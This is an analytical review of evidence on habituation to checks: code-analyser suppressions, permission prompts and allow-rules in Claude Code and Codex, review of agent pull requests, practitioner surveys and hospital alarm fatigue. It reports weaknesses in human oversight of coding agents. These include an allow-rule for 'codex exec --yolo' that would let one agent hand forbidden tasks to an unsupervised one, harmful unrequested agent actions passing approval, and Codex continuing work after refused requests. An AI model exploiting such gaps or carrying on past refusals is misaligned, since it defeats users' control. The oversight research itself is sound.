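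A leftover comment does no harm until somebody writes new code that it also covers. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through successive versions and found 59 (about 4%) that later hid additional warnings, at least 184 in total. One comment at the top of a file originally silenced three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, somebody other than the original author had edited the file when the new warnings arose, and could not decide what to do about them because the comment hid them.

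Suppressions create the opposite problem to re-approval, because tools never prompt developers to reconsider them. Chrome's one-week overrides were a compromise, and Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that coding tools show suppressed warnings again after a certain time. A more modest remedy is to flag suppressions that no longer have any effect. Pylint can do this, but the option is off by default. Java's developers were reviewing a similar compiler warning in October 2025 (Joelsson, 2025, *RFR*, a message on their mailing list).

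A suppression can also be the right decision, and Hu and colleagues say developers shouldn't feel bad about using one. To find out how often suppressions were justified, they collected explanations from code histories, developers and reports by software engineering students. False positives were the most common reason, accounting for 34.4% of cases.

The students' cases had a large effect on that figure. They made up more than half of the total, and 51 of the false positives among them came from one fault in how a single tool read JavaScript. In the Python projects alone, about 31% of the suppressed warnings were false positives. For another 49%, developers agreed that the warning was correct but chose not to act on it, usually because they preferred their own coding conventions or thought the fix was not worth the effort.

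An earlier study, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. The researchers had expected false positives to explain most suppressed warnings, but they also found that these made up only a minor proportion. Many suppressions left a known weakness in the code for somebody to deal with later. Others arose because the tool's advice was misleading.

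False alarms explain about half of the bypasses at XTech, under a third of the suppressions in the Python projects and an even smaller share in the Java projects. These figures capture only their direct effect. If the cry-wolf theory is right, a developer who has seen many false alarms may also dismiss a real warning and call it unimportant or not worth the effort. None of these studies could detect this, because none compared how the same developers treated real warnings before and after a tool began raising more false alarms.

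Suppression comments also show only part of what teams have silenced. Of the 46 Python projects, 26 used a configuration file to switch off whole categories of warnings, but Hu and colleagues did not count these suppressions. A project with no suppression comments may therefore have unusually clean code, or it may have turned off the relevant warnings in its configuration file. Liargkovas and colleagues did count configuration files, but found suppressions of identifiable warnings in at most 259 of their 1,425 projects. The other 82% may have fixed their warnings, ignored them or seldom run the tool.

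Suppression counts can also mislead in the other direction. In one Python project, the count fell from 290 to 105 without any change to the code itself, because the developers replaced Pylint with another analyser and deleted the comments that Pylint had needed.

Teams that gave up on an analyser are missing from both studies. Hu and colleagues kept only projects with evidence that the developers used Pylint. Liargkovas and colleagues searched 12,720 Java repositories and kept the 1,425 whose current build files mentioned FindBugs or SpotBugs. They downloaded only the latest version of each, so a team that had removed the tool a year earlier would look the same as one that had never tried it. If noise drives some teams to remove an analyser, the remaining projects will make developers seem more tolerant of false alarms than they are.

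Many pipelines may also have little security testing to remove. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, cites work by Feio and colleagues that found security testing in CI pipelines to be shallow. A team without a serious security check in its pipeline may have found the check too noisy, but it could equally have never had the time to set one up.

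## Usage records from AI coding agents

Only the maker of a coding agent can see how its users as a whole answer permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. In August it put the figure at 97% and noted, for comparison, that users rejected 39% of plans. It argued that such a high approval rate suggests many people click through prompts by reflex.

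The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% in the earlier post to 3% in the later one. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer unwanted actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Both posts promote auto mode as a replacement for prompts, and neither gives the number of prompts or the period covered.

### What an approval rate can show

If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users who approve 97% would then be refusing three times as many requests as they need to, and what matters is which ones. These four hypothetical reviewers all approve 97%:

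| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 100% | 2.0% |
| Catches as many as the testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Refuses at random | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 0% | 3.0% |

Nobody has published the share of approval prompts that deserve refusal, but it may well be small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and the model labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. The share among Claude Code's prompts is probably higher, because Claude Code doesn't request approval for its safest actions. But an irreversible action, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, is often what the user wanted.

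OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent of auto mode, called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which the reviewing model approved 713 of 720 requests (99%). That is a higher rate than Claude Code's users reach, though the two products ask about different things, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Because a model doesn't get tired of prompts, the snapshot shows that a reviewer can approve almost everything without being fatigued.

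Plan rejections make a poor comparison because a plan covers a whole task, which gives the user many more things to object to. Someone who independently objects to 3% of individual steps would reject about 39% of 16-step plans. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Plan rejections do suggest that people will say no to Claude Code when a request raises a question they care about.

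As with Chrome's stored overrides, the approval rate also depends on which requests still reach the user. If someone who refuses three requests in 100 writes an allow-rule that covers 80 of the harmless ones, her approval rate falls from 97% to 85%, even though her judgement hasn't changed. The rate excludes users who switch prompts off altogether, and they may be the people most tired of prompts.

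Harmful actions get past manual approval in ordinary use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The rate in unflagged sessions is presumably much lower. Anthropic doesn't say whether users read the approval prompts for these actions, approved them without reading, or allowed the actions through an earlier rule.

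### Allow-rules and sessions without prompts

Settings are better evidence than approval rates that users bypass checks, because a broad rule removes the check no matter how attentive the user is. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Some rules allowed any shell command. Many more allowed every command that starts an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. The interpreter rules are almost as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

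Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for interpreter rules, but doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If they are percentages of users with rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad one. Even the lower figure would mean that prompts no longer protected about a quarter of users from the potentially most damaging commands, at least in projects where the rules applied.

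The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in the settings until someone deletes it, so the share can rise even if users aren't becoming more impatient or writing rules more often.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used `bypassPermissions`, the mode without prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weak evidence of harmful bypass because it combines people who work without any prompts with people who once stopped Claude Code from asking about `npm test`. The clearest evidence of bypass in Anthropic's data is that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, with nearly all prompts off.

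Even so, the 25% is a share of sessions, and a minority of heavy users could account for most of those sessions. Some of these users may have worked in an isolated environment, where Anthropic considers the mode suitable. The figure also leaves out sessions in which the user turned prompts off later.

OpenAI's own employees behave similarly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with `python`, though they give no number. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent without approvals. The first agent could therefore have passed any forbidden task to the second. These employees presumably know more than most people about what agents can do, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain all such rules.

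Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections it can reach, and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside. In the snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would produce about 14 prompts. Trębacz and colleagues say that many prompts concern routine network calls or simple scripts, and that frustration with them leads people to write broad rules or switch to Full Access, the mode without a sandbox. This is plausible, but their post, like Anthropic's, introduces a replacement for prompts, and usage logs don't record why someone changed a setting.

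### How supervision changes with experience

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve more actions automatically. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, or stretches of work by the agent, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

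Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That would be a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are mostly reversible, but it is less suitable for a deletion that takes a second, because the files are gone before the user can interrupt.

The rise in interruptions may also reflect longer turns. If users interrupt at a constant rate per minute, doubling the length of a turn would raise a 5% chance of interruption to nearly 10%, even if nobody watched more closely. Most interruptions probably have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

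The experienced users may have been more inclined than others to prefer automatic approval from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people finding a setting they had always wanted.

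Users can also have good reason to intervene less when an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Such figures can easily mislead, as outside data on Claude Code show. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by Jellyfish Research, which sells engineering analytics, reports low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But the analysis ends a turn when the user steps in, so very long turns almost by definition involve little user input. In one long run, the agent spent over three hours waiting for a CI process to finish.

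### Reviewers of agents' code

A user who approves an agent's commands carelessly might still review its code carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved some kinds of agent action without close review. Code review may therefore catch flaws that nobody looked for during the session, but it comes too late to stop a command from deleting something.

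*Habituation at the Gate*, the June 2026 analysis mentioned earlier, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The study compares the first and second halves of each person's reviews, and also divides all the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, by the reviewer's experience.

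| Measure | Earlier | Later | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the code | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approve the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last deciles |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last deciles |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last deciles |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

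Comparing halves is more reliable because it measures each reviewer against their own earlier decisions. The last decile may contain mostly the heaviest reviewers, who could have been more lenient from the start. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

Habituation is the study's preferred explanation, but the main alternative is that the agents' code improved. All four agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the study includes no measure of code quality. Careful reviewers would approve better code more often and request fewer changes. Better code could also raise the approval rate by reducing the number of reviews each pull request needs. A pull request approved at its second review instead of its third contributes one approval in two reviews rather than one in three.

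*Habituation at the Gate* argues that the 22% fall in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code just as thoroughly. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. However, the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as how hard reviewers look for them, so better code would produce the same pattern.

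Some of the study's other checks are more useful. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply approving them because there was less to read. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' code and 37.8% of human code in the same projects. By June the figure for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the figure for agents, which rules out a general loss of standards. But an improvement in agents' code would also produce this pattern. Developers may also have started giving agents the easier jobs and leaving the harder ones to people.

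The strongest argument that better code didn't cause the rise in approvals comes from a statistical model that separates reviewers' experience from the date. If updates to the agents had caused the rise, approvals should have increased with the date, but they increased mainly with the number of reviews a person had done. The model can't separate the two effects very well, because experience and the date increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Reviewers might also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions, in which case experience would have improved the code itself.

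The longer wait before each review suggests a growing workload. The wait is measured from the opening of the pull request and doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading, so they may have let agents' requests pile up and then gone through them quickly. Limited attention could explain this behavior even if reviewers had not become habituated.

All these figures exclude code that nobody reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by people and AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. If people increasingly merge the easiest changes without review, a study of reviews will miss those merges, and the changes left in its sample will become harder over time.

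Researchers would need to plant comparable flaws in early and late pull requests and count how many the reviewers found to tell whether habituation or better code explains the change. Anthropic's tester experiment did something similar with dangerous commands. Without such a test, *Habituation at the Gate* shows that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more flaws.

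### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

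| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share without a written comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A fixed amount of reviewer attention, which Turan's simulation assumes, would produce this pattern. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and reviewers may have had less to write once an AI tool had already pointed out the problems.

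The fall in human review from 89% to 68% was also partly due to the company's decision, late in the period, to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Engineers weren't asked to review those changes, so the fall isn't a measure of fatigue.

Reviewers don't seem to have scrutinised AI-written code less than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely than the others to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. However, this comparison cannot detect a decline in scrutiny that affected all code equally, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

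*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 332 active repositories and found that people reviewed merged AI pull requests less often than other merged pull requests, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor left no consistent gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of the difference.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled without an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that people merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the company had changed the review that decides what to merge. The revert rate is better evidence, because if lighter review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, developers would have had to undo them and the rate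 should have risen.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers were repairing AI-written code with new changes instead of reverting it. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests developers were simply busier. The researchers couldn't see whether a fix changed the same files as the earlier pull request, so they treat this result as suggestive.

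A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo it. Undiscovered security flaws therefore don't affect the revert rate, and neither does working code that will be hard to maintain. Serious flaws may also be too rare to affect the rate much. Suppose a company reverts 1% of its changes, and 0.2% of the changes its developers submit contain a security flaw. If reviewers who used to catch half of those flaws stopped catching any, twice as many would reach users. Even if the company found and reverted every one, its revert rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%.

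The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays steady, because the company is releasing more changes. He et al. estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. The share of pull requests that were reverted therefore fell, but customers may have encountered more faulty releases than before.

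## Interviews and surveys of developers and security analysts

Practitioners seem to give conflicting answers about the checks they use. Developers who use code scanners complain far more about false alarms than about missed bugs, but in interviews about security scanners, nearly everyone was more worried about missed problems.

### What developers dislike about code scanners

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 16 developers at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry, all of whom had used static analysis. Most also ran an analyser during the interview and explained what they were doing as they read its warnings. All 20 thought such tools were worth using, but 19 said the results were hard to understand, 17 said the tools were hard to customise, 15 said they didn't fit into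 their work, and 14 complained about the output.

Johnson and colleagues put false alarms in the last group, together with long and badly organised lists of warnings, and did not count them separately. Some participants said false alarms would bother them less if the tool presented its results better. One had lost interest in a long FindBugs list because the warnings came without context. These complaints are mainly about effort, like the objections to Infer's overnight reports at Facebook.

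Most participants also wanted a way to set a warning aside temporarily. Some tools let them switch off a whole category of warnings, but one developer was afraid he would forget to switch it back on. His worry seems justified, since old suppressions in Python projects later hid new warnings.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 anonymous replies. Respondents chose up to five obstacles from a list of 15 and ranked them. Each obstacle's score was the sum of the reciprocals of its ranks, so a first place counted as 1 and a fifth place as 0.2. Having the wrong checks switched on by default, such as naming and spelling rules, scored highest. Bad warning messages came second and false alarms third. Missed bugs came second to last.

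Christakis and Bird advised tool makers to keep the share of false alerts to no more than 15–20%, based on what respondents said they would tolerate. They also concluded that developers stop using tools that raise many false alarms, but their evidence for this is weaker. Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had used an analyser and then stopped. Of these, 24% stopped because their team no longer required it, 21% because they couldn't find one that suited their needs, and 18% because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. False alarms may account for some of the remaining 37%, and may also have influenced the teams' decisions.

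A team can also keep running an analyser whose warnings people ignore. One respondent wrote that many people on their team did this because of false alarms. The survey is therefore better evidence that false alarms annoy developers than that they lead developers to abandon a tool. It also suggests that researchers who want to know why a team switched off a gate should interview whoever sets the team's policy, since individual developers often only follow it.

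False alarms are more prominent in the research literature. In *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) reviewed 89 papers on security scanners and counted how many mentioned each problem. More than two-thirds mentioned false alarms, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common problem. But researchers may repeat one another, or mention a problem because their own tool is meant to solve it. Wadhams and colleagues acknowledge that their counts measure how widely papers mention a problem, not how serious it is.

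### Practitioners who fear misses more

In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 practitioners about security scanners for about an hour each. The practitioners' products included car sensors, healthcare software and financial systems. Nearly all of them preferred a scanner with many false alarms to one that missed vulnerabilities. They generally tolerated a larger share of false alerts than the 20% limit proposed in earlier research, and some considered 80% or more workable.

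Two engineers gave good reasons for tolerating false alarms. One, who worked on car sensors, where a single bug could cost millions, didn't mind ten false alarms but said that a miss "is going to kill you". The other, who worked in law enforcement, saw a large number of false alarms as a sign that the scanner was working, and preferred an annoying scanner to one that missed security problems.

Participants generally opposed the principle behind Google's limits, which is to let developers decide what counts as an "effective" false positive. The law enforcement engineer worried that people would dismiss a new alert because it resembled one they had seen before. If enough developers did so, Google could disable an analyser whose alerts were correct.

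However, the participants hadn't chosen their scanners mainly to avoid missed vulnerabilities. Only one had tested scanners thoroughly, by trying 10 to 15 of them on a custom benchmark. The others mostly recalled choosing by reputation, ease of use, cost, corporate pressure or the need to comply with a standard. Without such a test, a team soon learns how many alarms a scanner raises but has little idea how many vulnerabilities it misses.

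They also used scanners to find what people overlook in manual review, yet they expected manual review to find whatever a faulty scanner missed. If the scanner and the reviewers both miss the same kind of flaw, nobody will find it.

Some developers' tolerance of false alarms was conditional. One, who worked on an open-source application server, was willing to sort through them if there were likely to be genuine problems among them. Someone who has checked dozens of alarms without finding a genuine problem may stop expecting to find one, as the cry-wolf theory predicts.

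### Why the answers differ

A difference in role probably doesn't explain much, since 18 of the 20 people Ami and colleagues interviewed were developers or engineers themselves. Role might be expected to matter because people who choose and run scanners would worry about breaches, while people who have to deal with the findings would worry about their time.

The two groups may have differed more in their interest in security. Ami and colleagues recruited half of their participants through professional contacts and half from an earlier survey, which had 39 valid responses from more than 2,000 invitations. Of the 35 survey respondents who worked for organisations, 29 called security extremely important to them, but only 22 thought it was that important to their organisation. At Microsoft, 19% of the invited developers replied, and 40% of those who did called security a top concern.

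The kind of bug should also matter. If *c* is the cost of handling an alarm and *L* is the loss from ignoring a real one, the earlier inequality implies that checking alarms is worthwhile as long as

false-alert share < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The loss from ignoring a correct warning about a naming rule might be only 1.25 times the effort of handling it, in which case a developer should accept a false-alert share of up to 20%. If the loss is five times the effort, the limit is 80%, and if it is 100 times the effort, the limit is 99%. The Microsoft survey covered analysers of every kind, including style checkers, while Ami and colleagues asked only about security, so both sets of answers could be reasonable. However, the Microsoft developers wanted analysers to find security problems more than any other kind, and still put missed bugs near the bottom of their complaints, which this explanation does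 not easily account for.

*L* also depends on who bears the loss. The car sensor engineer was talking about a company losing millions. People can easily take their employer's point of view in an interview, but at work they have to spend their own time on the alarm. This might explain why people who say they would accept any number of false alarms still override them, as developers at XTech did with about half of the secret scanner's warnings.

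The difference in questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Christakis and Bird asked what had made analysers difficult to use. Developers see every false alarm but usually don't know what the analyser has missed, so they are unlikely to mention misses. Ami and colleagues asked participants whether they preferred false alarms or misses, and explained the terms where necessary, which made participants think about the consequences of a miss. The same person could sincerely complain about false alarms in the first study and fear misses in the second.

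The disagreement is therefore probably smaller than it looks. The kind of bug and the harm from missing it fit the answers better than the respondent's role does. But separating their effects from the effect of which question was asked would require asking the same people both questions about the same checks.

### What security analysts call false

In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Their alarms work like advisory checks, because an analyst has to investigate before anything is done. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 21. Participants described very high rates of false alarms, but most of these were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool had correctly detected the event it was looking for but the event had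 a legitimate explanation.

Suppose a tool raises an alarm whenever somebody copies a large database at night. It raises 100 alarms in a year, 99 when an administrator is moving data to a new server and one when a thief is stealing it. Every alarm correctly reports copying, but an analyst looking for attacks will say that 99% of them are false. When practitioners say that they can live with 80% false positives, they could be counting only detection errors, or they could be including correct alarms about harmless activity. The 99% in the study's title reflects people's impressions and is not a count from alarm logs.

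To reduce the number of benign triggers, the tool would need more information about the organisation, such as which servers the administrators planned to move that night. Detecting copying more accurately wouldn't help. Benign triggers are also risky to suppress. If analysts silence the alarm for an administrator's copying, a thief who has taken over the administrator's account can copy the database without setting it off. By contrast, a team can safely set a scanner to ignore a product code it wrongly flagged as a password.

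### Unofficial ways around a rule

Interviews can also uncover bypasses that leave no record. Some participants in Ami and colleagues' study thought that code review would stop developers from evading a scanner. Others had evaded scanners themselves or worked with developers who had. One participant, from a software service company, described extreme pressure to get past the scanner because the security team would otherwise have withheld its approval. The participant's team also used to work late into the night to resolve the scanner's warnings. Approval depended on a clean scan, which developers could also get without making the code secure. Twenty interviews can't show how common evasion is, and people who are currently evading a scanner have good reason not to mention it.

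Employees who get around a rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational organisation. They found that some security-conscious employees who considered an official rule unworkable had replaced it with one of their own. They called these replacements shadow security, because security staff and senior managers usually didn't know about them. Shadow security is what some employees turn to when they run out of willingness to follow official rules, a limit described by the compliance budget.

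For example, a company might require its security team to approve every release, but the team takes three days to reply. The engineers agree among themselves to release urgent fixes once a senior colleague has read them, and they request official approval afterwards. An auditor would see a series of bypasses, although somebody had checked every change. The earlier formula for effective protection would also understate the protection here, because it assumes that every harmful change that bypasses the gate gets through.

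The engineers' own rule has weaknesses too. The senior colleague may not know about a risk in another team's system, and the security team can't correct a procedure it hasn't heard of. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse accepted that such replacements may be less secure than the official policy would be in theory, but considered them the best compromise employees could find between doing their jobs and managing the risks they understood. They advised organisations to learn from these replacements instead of trying to eliminate them. In the example, the company would learn that it needs a faster approval for urgent fixes.

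### What users of coding agents say

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026, then used their answers to write a survey. They recruited respondents through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media, and 115 people gave valid answers. Eight of them had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 to answer the questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one statement.

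| Statement | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| I look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The interviews suggest several reasons why people become less careful. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar, which sounds like habituation. The same person also said there were too many requests to go through, which fits the attention-budget model better. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Even a participant who read the requests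 found it exhausting, so some of the 47.7% may not keep it up.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found some sign that people review risky requests more closely, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. About 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected services. But 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

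One participant interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the participant couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits set by the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn against tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because a user who repeatedly clicked "allow" may have been tired or in a hurry.

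Some users replace the prompts with their own safeguards, much as employees do in shadow security. Participants described approving most actions in advance while keeping certain commands and credentials off limits, or relying on backups and Git to undo mistakes. In the survey, 50.5% of respondents set limits on the agent before it started work. Blocking the agent's access to a folder may protect someone who has stopped reading prompts better than another approval request would.

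People who give agents more freedom don't generally seem to compensate by using more safeguards. Wu and colleagues asked how independently respondents let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and compared the answers with respondents' use of safeguards. None of the 110 comparisons showed a reliable association. However, greater independence was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons.

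Respondents who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because careless approval leads to incidents that people then know about, or because some respondents were more candid than others about both worrying practices around them and their own carelessness.

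### How far to trust what people say about their own care

Salerno and colleagues think that the share of respondents who said they had become less careful, 33.6%, is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. Their survey contains some evidence of this. In a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, although only 47.7% had said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore claimed to pay close attention without claiming to read carefully. At least nine of those who said they had become less careful did not say in the attention question that their attention was limited or had declined. Answers changed considerably with small changes in wording, and respondents described themselves more favourably when the question was more general.

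The way the survey selected people probably hid some carelessness too. The eight respondents who had never noticed a permission request skipped the questions about prompts. Some may have switched prompts off, or clicked through them so automatically that they didn't remember them. But Salerno and colleagues note that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part, and some of these people may have been unusually irritated by prompts or unusually careful.

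People may also be unaware of their own lapses. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without checking it properly. Some had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter much. Others realised only afterwards, for instance when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Surveys miss lapses that respondents never noticed, and people have no reason to look back at a dangerous command that did no visible damage.

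In a later experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants often missed these defects and still felt highly confident. They usually did some checking, but it was too general to reveal the problem. The experiment tested how people check finished code, not how they answer permission prompts. Still, someone who reads a prompt without understanding the command could sincerely report having read it carefully.

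The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If 47.7% of them had read every request carefully, and careful readers had recognised the danger, they would have refused at least three times as many. The comparison is rough because the testers were different people working in an artificial setting, but it suggests that many people who say they read carefully either don't do so every time or can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

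## Records from hospitals, factories and password systems

Records from some older fields can show whether people were right to ignore a particular check, which people's own accounts of how careful they are can't. Pharmacists have reviewed patients' charts to judge how doctors responded to drug alerts. Accident insurers have inspected machines whose guards operators had disabled, and computer scientists have tested the passwords people chose when a university made them change their old ones.

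### Bedside alarms

A bedside monitor in intensive care sounds an alarm when the patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. The alarm is advisory, because treatment continues whether or not a nurse responds. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, intensive-care nurses face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignore alarms or inappropriately turn them off.

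Most of these alarms need no response, but estimates of the share vary. *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*, a trade-press summary of a 2013 safety alert published by Becker's ASC, puts it at 85% to 99%. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable, meaning that staff should intervene within a set time. For a patient with 150 alarms a day, the number needing action would range from one or two, using the 99% estimate, up to 34, using the 23% figure.

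As in security operations centres, the share of alarms reported as false depends on whether researchers include benign triggers, such as an alarm for a brief but real drop in blood oxygen. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* classes such alarms as nonactionable. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a study by Inokuchi and colleagues in which 93.6% of alarms were false. The remaining 6.4% were the clinically significant alarms, so the 93.6% probably includes correct alarms that needed no action.

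Nurses can reduce needless alarms by setting alarm limits to suit each patient, much as a team adjusts a scanner's threshold. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of such efforts, describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rate by 15% removed 43% of nonactionable alarms without compromising patient safety. However, serious harm from a missed alarm is rare, so finding no harm is reassuring only if the study included a great many patients.

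Training nurses to manage alarms also seemed to help in the study that cites Inokuchi. Observers counted 694 alarms before the training, 79.5% of them false, and 522 afterwards, 48.9% of them false. False alarms fell by more than half, from about 552 to 255. But true alarms rose from about 141 to 262, which is hard to attribute to the training. The patients in the second period may have been sicker, or the observers may have judged alarms differently. Either could also have affected the count of false alarms.

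Software can filter alarms too. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review of 69 publications, found that most tried to remove technically false alarms, and recommended more work on alarms that are correct but need no action. The review describes the evidence that software can relieve alarm fatigue as strong. However, reducing alarms makes a ward safer only if nurses then answer the important ones sooner, and a lower alarm count doesn't show that they do. Nurses who have learned to distrust a monitor might keep ignoring it for some time after it improves.

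### Deaths linked to alarms

Writers on alarm fatigue often cite the 80 alarm-related deaths in a database kept by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) reports that figure and also more than 560 such deaths, over what it describes as a similar period, in a database kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices.

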